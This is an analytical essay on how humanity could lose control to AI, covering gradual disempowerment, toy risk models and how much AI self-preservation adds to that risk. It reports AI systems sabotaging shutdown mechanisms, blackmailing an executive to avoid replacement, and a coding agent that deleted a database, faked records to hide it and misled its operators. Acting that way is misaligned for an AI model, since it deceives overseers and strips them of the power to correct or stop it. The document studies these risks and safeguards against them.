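States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government funded by taxes has to keep its taxpayers productive, and soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state with a rentier state, which gets most of its income from oil or another resource and so has less reason to listen to its citizens.

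Culture has depended on people to make it, repeat it and pay attention to it, so an idea that ruined everyone who held it would eventually run out of followers. That limit weakens when AI systems write and recommend stories and keep people company, because ideas can then spread without being good for anyone.

The comparison with rentier states has the most evidence behind it, since many oil states are autocracies. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government's need for taxpayers is only one protection among several. The autocratic oil states also still have human rulers, so the comparison makes it plausible that ordinary citizens would lose influence, but not that everyone would.

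The evidence about culture is weaker. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the decline starts there, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It claims that recommendation algorithms on social media have already radicalised politics and changed election results. But the work it cites for this dates from 2014, too early to document most of these effects.

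Sharma and colleagues suggest a more modest beginning, in which people compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win because they are faster, and the people in them mostly pass on what the AI produces, a growing share of important work will drift away from human values while people still put their names to it. The conversations Sharma and colleagues studied don't test this conjecture.

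### How damage to one institution blocks repairs to another

People usually use one institution to correct another. Governments regulate firms, and journalists and voters restrain governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken all of these checks at the same time. Firms that no longer need workers would have less to fear from strikes and more money to spend on lobbying. Culture shapes what voters ask for, and governments shape what firms and media may do.

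Some repairs only replace one dependence with another. If a government taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of on finding work, and the government needs neither their work nor their taxes. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines such a government. Elections continue and representatives still vote, but they ratify what AI systems recommend, and the real decisions are made earlier, inside those systems.

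A rough model shows how this could make a loss permanent. Let $x$ be the share of their original influence that people still have, and assume that it is the same in the economy, the culture and the state. Each year AI takes over a fraction $d$ of that influence, and people win back some of what they have lost. If they can repair each institution only with the help of the other two, the change over one year might be

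$$x_{\text{next}} - x = 0.5\,x^2(1-x) - d\,x$$

The term $1-x$ is the influence people have lost and could win back. The $x^2$ is there because a repair needs both of the other institutions. All the numbers are invented.

In a model where no AI defends itself, a loss of control can still be permanent. If AI takes over 10% of human influence a year, that influence falls at first and then settles at about 72%. At 20% a year, it falls to 30% after 12 years and 27% after 13. If people bring the rate back down to 10% after 12 years, their influence recovers to 72% over several decades. If they wait until year 13, it never recovers, because below about 28% they lose influence faster than they can win it back.

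But this result depends heavily on the assumption that every repair needs both of the other institutions. If one is enough, so that $x$ replaces $x^2$, people recover to 80% from any starting point above zero once the rate is back at 10%. Recovery therefore depends on people keeping some means of repair that doesn't rely on too many damaged institutions at once. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to worry that they won't, but nobody has measured how strongly real institutions depend on one another for repair.

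### When every measure looks good

People also have to notice that something is wrong. In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how they might not. He observes that machine learning is good at achieving goals that are easy to measure over a short time. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many arguments and see which ones work, but nobody can find out by trial and error whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano expects AI to widen the gap between how well society can pursue these two kinds of goals. Society would get better and better at reaching measurable targets that only roughly match what people care about.

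Firms would then raise their profits, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, and the advisers around them would persuade them that their money was having an effect.

People would deal with the early cases by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. Later the systems would become too complex for people to do this unaided, so they would use AI to choose the measures, and that AI would also be aiming at something easy to measure. Christiano expects no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a while, and there would be honest disagreement about whether AI systems were serving worse purposes than shareholders and corrupt officials do now. A state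 that slowed down would fall behind the others.

The first part of this story is familiar, since organisations have always gamed their targets. The later step, in which people lose the ability to choose better targets, rests on argument rather than direct evidence. It could happen even if none of the systems had any interest in survival. Christiano introduces that interest only in the second half of the essay, where some systems seek influence for themselves and could turn a slow decline into a sudden and total loss of control.

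### What people would lose

"Disempowerment" can mean several things, and some of them are much worse than others. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three:

- Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form relationships.
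- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Bales focuses mainly on AI systems that actively seize power. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and he considers the case for expecting this speculative. In two notes he allows that many systems with narrow goals could together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without any system aiming to do so, which is closer to the gradual route. He sets this aside because the interactions are too complex to model in passing.

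The gradual route leads most directly to disenfranchisement. The households that buy 14% of the economy's output may live very comfortably, with no machine ordering them around, but they have little effect on what happens next. Incapacitation would require absolute disempowerment, which is a much stronger claim and needs its own argument. Someone willing to accept wealth without influence might not even regard disenfranchisement as a disaster. 80,000 Hours lists this among the reasons not to worry and says that a world managed by benevolent AI could look like a utopia, but it worries that people might end up in a much worse arrangement without ever choosing it.

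### Who or what would keep the systems running

If no AI system defends itself, a loss of control can be permanent only if something else keeps people from switching the systems off. The most ordinary obstacle is that the services they provide would stop. A country can't switch off the systems that run its payments, hospitals and food deliveries unless people or other systems can take over.

The cost of replacing a flawed system can grow simply because people wait. Suppose the system costs a country 2% of national income every year, and replacing it would cost 12% once. Replacement would pay for itself after six years, but a government that looks only four years ahead sees a cost of 12% and a saving of 8%, so it keeps the system. If the country's growing dependence adds 3 percentage points a year to the cost of replacement, the next government, four years later, would have to spend 24% for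 the same saving. Each government makes the choice that looks better over its own term, so the system is never replaced.

Lost skills also make control harder to regain. Caseworkers who have forgotten the rules can relearn them from older colleagues, but if the whole profession has retired, somebody first has to reconstruct what its members knew.

Costs of this kind can make even an inanimate thing hard to replace. *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. Britain chose its standard gauge by law in 1846, after a long industrial dispute, and every line and locomotive built afterwards made it more expensive to change. Still, people can change a gauge if they plan for it. In 1886, after months of preparation, railways across the American South converted more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. They had agreed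 on the date and knew exactly what they wanted instead. A society that had lost the skills to run its own services would not know exactly what it wanted instead.

People with something to lose may also be obstacles. Jedlička expects AI companies, their employees and their suppliers to form an "AI-loyalist" bloc that defends the systems its income depends on and encourages further dependence on them. 80,000 Hours imagines a company whose share price plummets when the board tries to overrule its AI's advice, because the AI had the better strategy. It also imagines officials who don't understand the AI behind a public service well enough to change it successfully. These cases are hypothetical, but the general pattern is familiar, since industries have often lobbied to protect profitable but harmful products.

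Users may also defend a system. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Users campaigned again when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, but this time the company went ahead.

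Users defended GPT-4o because they liked its warm and agreeable manner, and they kept it available for about six months longer than OpenAI had planned. This did not require the model to want anything. The case is small, because keeping the model cost OpenAI little, nobody's safety depended on removing it quickly, and the company eventually retired it. It shows that attached users can delay a retirement, but not that they can prevent one. The pressure would have been stronger if the model had been caring for people's elderly parents. Jedlička expects people to form attachments to AI as it enters family life and care, but he also expects some of them to react against it and demand their independence back.

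### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička's main criticism is that stories of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. In the accounts of Kulveit and colleagues and of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, he finds only feedback that makes the decline worse, while people do nothing as society slides towards catastrophe. He thinks this is unrealistic. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

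He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union has strong traditions of regulation and social insurance, and China's government tightly controls its economy. If even one large region kept people in charge of its institutions, others could copy its example and relearn lost skills there.

This criticism changes the model's result. Suppose people can win back another 2 percentage points of influence a year by some means that doesn't depend on the three institutions, such as organised protest. With AI taking over 10% a year, they recover from any starting point, so the trap disappears.

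But protest may depend on the same things. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. The screenwriters could stop production because the studios had no other way to get usable scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which the studios would have one. Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, when the harm is still small and fewer people see a reason to resist.

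Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to hold off any later revolution. This partly concedes the original objection, because somebody would then be defending the arrangement by force. But the defenders could be human rulers with obedient machines, and making those machines indifferent to their own shutdown would not help the people revolting.

Past automation is another reason for optimism. People have handed most farm work to machines without losing control of farming. Displaced workers moved into jobs that machines couldn't do, so employers and governments still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that workers couldn't do this again if AI outperformed people at nearly every kind of work. They are right if AI reaches that level and costs less than people do, but we can't tell from the history of earlier machines whether it will.

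Formal models have not settled the dispute. Jedlička cites a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI systems improve themselves until they reach a technological singularity. The model assumes that only limited resources disturb the process, so it leaves out the social resistance that he considers decisive. His own argument relies on historical analogies, and he acknowledges that AI need not repeat them.

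### Whether obedient AI would prevent it

The researcher Carl Shulman argued in the comments on *What failure looks like* that people could ask AI systems for help if the systems are honest and obedient. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo most of the damage, such as the manipulation that results when Facebook maximises clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo the damage, Shulman said, the decline would continue to a near-total loss of control. He therefore considers situations between these two outcomes unstable.

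In his answers, Christiano said that he expected people to solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, and that he was describing what failure would look like if they didn't. He also agreed that AI systems would take over by force not long after the slow phase, perhaps within about a year, because progress would be so fast by then. He focused on the slow phase because it was the last time people could have done something. On that view, the decline that no AI defends would be brief rather than last for centuries, and it would end in a takeover that AI systems would defend.

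Honest advisers would help most if people lacked information. They might tell a board that automating its decisions will raise profits, and that people will lose influence over the economy if every firm does the same. A board in the position of the two competing firms could believe both claims and automate anyway. Helping the firms negotiate and enforce an agreement would be more useful than warning them, but an adviser that serves one company has no particular reason to suggest an agreement that costs that company money.

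Owners and voters would keep their legal powers, and an obedient system would carry out a lawful order to stop. But that helps little if nothing else can do the system's work. Whether people in that position have lost control depends partly on how much stopping the system would harm them. They are still in control if they can stop it with moderate hardship, but not if they would starve without it.

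If every AI system does exactly what its owner wants, the owners decide what happens. That could be terrible for everyone else, but it wouldn't be disenfranchisement in Bales's sense, which excludes even a world run by a single human dictator. So the complaint that gradual disempowerment needs misaligned AI is partly right. Humanity as a whole loses control only if there is a goal conflict, as in Critch's story, that affects even the most powerful people.

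That conflict doesn't have to come from the AI systems' own aims. A system can maximise the profit or approval rating its owner chose, even if the result is no longer what the owner wants. An owner who notices may still be unable to change much. For example, a shareholder who dislikes what a company has become can sell the shares, but the company carries on as before.

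## How much self-preservation adds to the risk

People can lose control of AI even if no system tries to survive, but developers still need to know how much self-preservation adds to the risk. This marginal contribution is the probability of loss of control minus what that probability would be if no system tried to preserve itself. Nobody can measure either probability today. But splitting each route to loss of control into parts shows what the answer depends on, and people who disagree about the total may find that they disagree about only one of the parts.

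### Starting, and failing to stop

If a route begins with probability $b$ and correction then fails with probability $f$, it leads to lasting loss of control with probability $b \times f$.

Self-preservation mainly affects $f$, because it starts to matter when people might notice a problem and act on it. Wanting to keep running doesn't give a system a harmful goal, and managers don't skip reviews because of what their system wants.

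In 2025, a coding agent wiped a company's database. According to *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, the agent then created more than 4,000 fake user records that masked the deletion. It also wrongly told its operators that they couldn't roll the database back, which delayed the recovery. The deletion started the harm, and the concealment made correction more likely to fail. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see rudimentary self-preservation in the concealment, though an agent aiming only to look successful might have done the same.

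Self-preservation can also lead a model to cause harm in the first place. In Anthropic's blackmail tests, several models blackmailed an executive when they faced replacement but had no goal conflict with the company, so removing the self-preservation motive might sometimes prevent the harmful act.

### A worked example

Consider an invented example in which loss of control can happen in only two ways, which are independent of each other. An AI system can pursue a harmful goal, or competition can push people to delegate decisions that they can't check.

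| Route | Chance that it begins | Correction fails, with self-preservation | Correction fails, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful goal pursuit | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Delegation under competition | 30% | 30% | 25% |

Removing self-preservation greatly reduces the risk from an AI system that pursues harmful goals, because the system no longer hides or fights back to stay in operation. It reduces the risk from delegation only a little. The usual obstacles to human control there are tired reviewers, lost skills and the pressure to keep up with rivals, which are the same whether or not the system resists being replaced.

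The probability that at least one route ends in loss of control is

$$\text{with self-preservation: } 1-(1-0.20\times0.60)(1-0.30\times0.30) \approx 19.9\%$$

$$\text{without it: } 1-(1-0.20\times0.25)(1-0.30\times0.25) \approx 12.1\%$$

Self-preservation adds 7.8 percentage points to the risk of loss of control, or about 39% of the total. Most of this comes through harmful goal pursuit. Without self-preservation, the risk from harmful goal pursuit falls from 12% to 5%, while the risk from delegation falls only from 9% to 7.5%.

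On these numbers, self-preservation would be well worth removing, but most of the risk would remain. Preventing the delegation route from starting would help about as much, cutting the total risk to 12%. Self-preservation would account for all of the risk only if people always managed to correct systems that didn't protect themselves.

### The input that matters most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

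| Change to the example | Risk with self-preservation | Risk without it | Share due to self-preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 12.1% | 39% |
| Without self-preservation, correction of harmful goal pursuit fails 10% of the time | 19.9% | 9.4% | 53% |
| Without self-preservation, correction of harmful goal pursuit fails 50% of the time | 19.9% | 16.8% | 16% |
| Harmful goal pursuit begins with probability 10% | 14.5% | 9.8% | 32% |
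| Harmful goal pursuit begins with probability 40% | 30.8% | 16.8% | 46% |
| Delegation begins with probability 60% | 27.8% | 19.3% | 31% |
| With self-preservation, correction of delegation fails 50% of the time | 25.2% | 12.1% | 52% |

The share of the risk that comes from self-preservation depends most on how often people would fail to correct a harmful system that didn't resist shutdown. Self-preservation accounts for more than half of the risk if they would fail one time in ten, and about a sixth if they would fail half the time.

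The choice of figure depends on how quickly someone expects harm to develop and whether they think anyone would notice it. Someone who expects most AI errors to be slow and visible will choose a figure near 10%, while someone who expects fast, irreversible harm, or systems that hide their goals for reasons other than self-preservation, will choose something closer to 50%. They could agree completely about what goals AI systems have and still disagree about how much self-preservation matters.

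The chance that harmful goal pursuit begins has a large effect on how much risk self-preservation adds, but less effect on self-preservation's share of the total risk. Raising that chance from 10% to 40% increases the added risk from under 5 percentage points to about 14. A government deciding how much to spend on the problem should look at the increase in percentage points. The share is more useful for dividing a fixed budget between problems.

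The assumption that the routes are independent turns out to matter little for the share. If the two losses never happened together, the totals would be 21% and 12.5%, and self-preservation's share would be 40%. If they overlapped as much as possible, the totals would be 12% and 7.5%, and the share would be 38%. (This covers only coincidence. It doesn't cover one route making another more dangerous, which matters much more.)

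Most existing experiments don't measure how much self-preservation adds to the risk of losing control. In tests by Palisade Research, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced sabotage but didn't eliminate it for some models. These results are evidence that a system may try to keep running, whatever its reason, but they don't show how often people would fail to stop it outside a sandbox.

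How much self-preservation adds to the risk depends partly on whether a system can copy itself to places that people don't control. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence on such autonomous replication as speculative, because the two studies they found conflict. They also warn that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without taking irresponsible risks. The 60% in the example may therefore remain a matter of judgement for a long time.

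Estimating how often correction fails without self-preservation should be easier, since nobody has to build a dangerous system to do it. An organisation could run the same emergency drill twice, once with an agent that stops when told and once with an agent instructed to hide and resist, and compare how often its staff recover in time. The Institute for Security and Technology has run two tabletop exercises that included loss of control, and they revealed a gap in how people understood its consequences. Similar exercises could also record how long participants take to notice a problem and whether they can still fix it by then.

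Real incidents also show how long people need to notice a problem. OpenAI, for example, took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Planting errors in delegated work and having people practice without the AI would provide similar evidence about delegation.

### Why the shares can't be added

When people delegate work to an AI system, they give it the access that makes self-preservation dangerous. A system that acts to keep itself running becomes much harder to remove once it manages a company's passwords, backups and payments.

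Self-preservation also makes delegation harder to undo. A system that expects to be replaced could leave its work undocumented, or advise managers against training the staff who might take over from it. In the sensitivity table, raising the failure rate for correcting delegation from 30% to 50% increased self-preservation's share from 39% to 52%.

A second invented example illustrates the interaction with numbers. The table gives the chance that a system's pursuit of a harmful goal ends in lasting loss of control.

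| | Little delegation | Heavy delegation |
|---|---|---|
| System accepts shutdown | 10% | 30% |
| System protects itself | 20% | 70% |

Self-preservation alone adds 10 percentage points to a baseline risk of 10%, heavy delegation alone adds 20, and both together add 60. When both are present, removing self-preservation lowers the risk from 70% to 30%, a 57% reduction, and removing heavy delegation lowers it to 20%, a 71% reduction. These reductions sum to 128% because 30 of the 70 points require both factors, so they are counted in both reductions.

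The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the overlap so that the shares do add up. It averages what each factor adds over both orders in which the two could appear. Here it assigns 25 points to self-preservation and 35 to delegation, on top of the 10 that would exist anyway. This is a fair way to divide responsibility for the risk, but a developer can't use it to predict what would happen if one of the factors were removed.

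Removing self-preservation from AI systems would probably lead people to trust them with more. In the first example, removing it lowers the total risk from 19.9% to 12.1%. If the chance that unchecked delegation begins then rises from 30% to about 63%, the total goes back to 19.9%. That is a large increase, but a smaller one would still cancel part of the benefit.

### Which premises need self-preservation

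*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, makes the best-known step-by-step argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity. The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and only some of them involve self-preservation.

| Carlsmith's premise, shortened | Does it need self-preservation? |
|---|---|
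| People become able to build, at an affordable cost, highly capable AI systems that plan and understand the uses of power | No |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | No |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | No, though self-preservation is one way to seek power |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion | No, for the same reason |
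| Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | Not strictly, but self-preservation makes it more likely |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | No |

The middle premises of Carlsmith's argument are about seeking power, and self-preservation is only one form of that. Carlsmith lists five forms, drawn from Bostrom and Omohundro: preserving oneself, protecting one's goals from change, improving one's abilities, developing technology and acquiring resources. An agent that lacked only self-preservation could still do the other four, so the argument would still apply, but with a lower probability at some steps.

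Carlsmith gives an example that seems to support a bigger role for self-preservation. An AI system runs an electricity grid that should supply two towns, but in certain storms it sends power to only one of them. It doesn't hack into other computers to do this or resist when people take it off the grid. Carlsmith considers it much less dangerous than a system that does both. He is surely right, but the two systems differ in both resource acquisition and self-preservation, so the example can't show which accounts for the difference in danger.

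Carlsmith compares ordinary technological disasters to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid being cleaned up. The contrast with AI is mostly about correction, as is the fifth premise. He doesn't think correction is bound to fail. Frightening accidents could lead to recalls, new laws and even worldwide bans, and he notes that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States.

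Carlsmith describes several ways attempts to correct AI systems could fail. AI capabilities might grow too quickly for people to learn from early failures. Safe methods might cost more, so that cautious developers fall behind. Neither problem requires self-preservation. Harmful systems might also behave well for years after deployment and seek power only when circumstances change. An agent could do that to protect itself, or to protect a plan it expects people to block. Self-preservation is clearest in his example of a system with so many backup copies that removing it would require something as drastic as shutting down the internet.

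Carlsmith put the probability of the whole scenario at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. These figures cover all forms of power-seeking together, so they do not isolate self-preservation's share of the risk. They also leave out loss of control in which no AI seeks power, so even a precise estimate of that share would overstate self-preservation's share of all loss-of-control risk.

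*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as separate claims, including that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals and that this will lead to permanent disempowerment. Neither claim mentions survival. The division between them resembles the one between how a route to loss of control begins and the failure to correct it.

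Uuk and colleagues summarise a more compact argument by Dung (2025), which has four premises. First, people will be able to build AI systems that could disempower humanity by 2100. Second, they will build such systems because they can't coordinate to stop. Third, some of those systems will be misaligned, because alignment is hard. Fourth, misaligned systems will try to disempower humanity, because doing so helps with a wide range of goals.

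Only the claim that AI systems will try to disempower people could depend on self-preservation, and self-preservation is just one of several reasons for that claim, as in Carlsmith's argument. Dung's premise about coordination does not depend on self-preservation in AI systems because it is about people.

Carlsmith disagrees with Critch about where the greatest danger lies. Critch wants researchers to concentrate on interactions between many people and many AI systems, whereas Carlsmith says he would feel substantially better if developers could reliably make a single system do what its designers intend. In the worked example, their disagreement is roughly about how much of the risk comes through delegation under competition. If Critch is right, that share is larger and self-preservation's share is smaller.

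### What researchers said when asked about scenarios

Surveys of experts have often asked for a single probability of catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes one from 2012 to 2014, in which the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned 550 people. Those in the philosophy of AI and similar fields put the probability at around 20%, and technical researchers put it at around 7%. Such figures measure how worried people are without identifying what they expect to go wrong.

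In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option.

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI taking control of the future, and the median respondent gave those three a combined 50%. One was the kind of takeover readers associate with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the other two were the two halves of Christiano's *What failure looks like*.

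The survey didn't ask about self-preservation, but its results allow a rough comparison. The mean probability for each scenario was between 15% and 18%. Means can be added, unlike medians, so respondents gave an average of 30% to 36% to the two scenarios in which AI systems deliberately seek power. Self-preservation isn't essential to both of those, but even if it were, about two thirds of the probability would be on other scenarios. One of these, from the first half of Christiano's essay, doesn't require any system to have an interest in survival.

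The survey is a weak basis for any precise figure. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario. Respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey's very broad definition of an AI catastrophe also technically included disasters that a well-used AI could have prevented, so some of the probability may be unrelated to loss of control.

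The answers also predate the wide use of AI agents. About 69% of the respondents had already lowered their estimate for the *Superintelligence* scenario since entering the field, although Clarke and colleagues point out that these respondents may simply have come to expect a different scenario first.

The research group AI Impacts also treats destructive competition as a separate scenario. As general evidence, it again cites a single survey result, machine learning researchers' median estimate of a 5% to 10% chance of human extinction. A more useful survey would have separate questions on how likely each route is to begin and how likely people are to correct it if the system doesn't resist.

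### Matching safeguards to routes

The worked example can also show which inputs each safeguard changes. The table starts from the original inputs, with systems that protect themselves. The size of each improvement is invented, so the ranking means nothing, but the match between safeguards and inputs is realistic.

| Safeguard | What it changes | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 19.9% |
| Systems that accept shutdown | Correction fails 25% of the time on both routes | 12.1% |
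| More capacity to review AI decisions | Correction fails 45% of the time for harmful goals and 15% for delegation | 13.1% |
| Limits on access | Harmful goal pursuit begins with probability 10% | 14.5% |
| Agreements between rivals | Delegation begins with probability 15% | 16.0% |
| Review, limits on access and agreements together | | 6.6% |
| All four together | | 3.7% |

AI systems that accept shutdown reduce the risk from harmful goal pursuit more than other loss-of-control risks, provided somebody tells them to stop in time. They do little to reduce the risk from delegation, where the main obstacle to shutting a system down is people's dependence on it.

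The capacity to review what AI systems do helps on both routes to loss of control, because people have to notice a fault before they can correct it. It also makes a system's acceptance of shutdown more useful, because people learn sooner that they should switch it off.

Limits on access work whatever the system's motive is. If a system can't reach the company's bank accounts, it can't empty them, whether to survive, to finish a task or by mistake. Carlsmith describes a trade-off between such limits and better goals. Designers need to find a set of situations in which a system's goals don't lead it to seek power, and keep the system within that set. The larger the set, the less they have to rely on restricting the system. Limits also weaken the interaction between delegation and self-preservation, because they withhold the access that a self-protecting system would use.

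Of the four safeguards in the table, agreements between rivals have the smallest effect, but the table probably understates it. Only agreements act directly on competition, which will tempt firms to loosen limits on access and cut back on review. Whether the other safeguards last could therefore depend on an agreement. An agreement would have little direct effect on a system that already had a harmful goal and the means to pursue it.

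With the other three safeguards in place, systems that accept shutdown lower the risk from 6.6% to 3.7%. This 2.9-point reduction is smaller than the 7.8 points they provide on their own, but it still removes over 40% of the remaining risk. So the case for building such systems doesn't depend on self-preservation being the main danger, though it weakens if developers use them as a reason to drop the other three safeguards.

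### What the official warning signs would miss

Policymakers need some way to tell whether a route has begun. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. Analysts decide in advance which signs to look for and then record any that appear. The report lists seven signs of a coming loss of control:

- scheming
- manipulation
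- deception
- self-preservation
- acquiring resources without permission
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that only resembled the intended one during training
- drift, in which a system gradually becomes less safe after deployment

Self-preservation is only one of the seven items on the list, but its definition is broad enough to include concealing errors and resisting changes to goals. An agent could do both without caring whether it keeps running. Someone who counted these cases as self-preservation would overestimate how often survival was the motive.

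All seven signs are behaviours of AI systems. They cover harmful goal pursuit well, and one of them, goal misgeneralisation, covers some of the errors that delegation allows to spread. In one of the report's examples, a system that distributes humanitarian aid learns to maximise speed and neglects the people hardest to reach, and nobody notices because monitoring is poor. But none of the signs would show that monitoring had become poor, that staff had forgotten how to do the work, or that a rival had made it too expensive to stop using the system.

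The report's signs of loss of control mostly fit losing control *of* AI, when a system gets around safety measures. This is surprising, because the report distinguishes that from losing control *to* AI, when people hand over decisions or can't resist what they don't understand. It compares the second kind to Soviet citizens gradually giving up control to the party. It also predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually, through AI's influence on economic and social life.

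The report's warning scale has the same gap. Level 0 means nobody has seen any of the signs, and level 5 means corrective measures no longer work and harm is occurring on a large scale. The levels in between depend mainly on how often the signs appear and how many appear together. A benefits office whose system never deceived or resisted anyone could stay near the bottom of the scale until its staff discovered they could no longer correct the system.

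The scale could also exaggerate some small incidents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count three signs in the deletion of the company's database, along with concealment and real harm. That meets three of the first four criteria they list for level 4, "severe", with only widespread incidents missing. But they also describe the case as isolated and quickly contained, so a scale that measured how well correction worked would have placed it much lower.

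The EU's Code of Practice defines loss of control more broadly but has a similar emphasis. Uuk and colleagues note that loss of control is one of four systemic risks the Code requires companies to assess. Under its definition, a country too dependent on a model to stop using it could arguably have lost control. But the sources of risk the Code names, such as deception, are things a model might do. The Code is addressed to companies that develop general-purpose models. These companies can test a model for deception, but they can't easily tell whether a benefits office still has staff who know the rules.

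A bipartisan bill in the US Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, also defines a loss-of-control scenario by the system's behaviour. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the conditions include the system disobeying instructions, operating beyond its intended scope and subverting shutdown. An obedient system that people depended on too much to switch off would meet none of these.

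The organisations that use AI would have to supply the missing signs. They could report what share of important decisions a person really reviews, how many planted errors the reviewers catch, and how long the organisation could operate with the system turned off. A regulator could collect these figures without knowing the system's goals.
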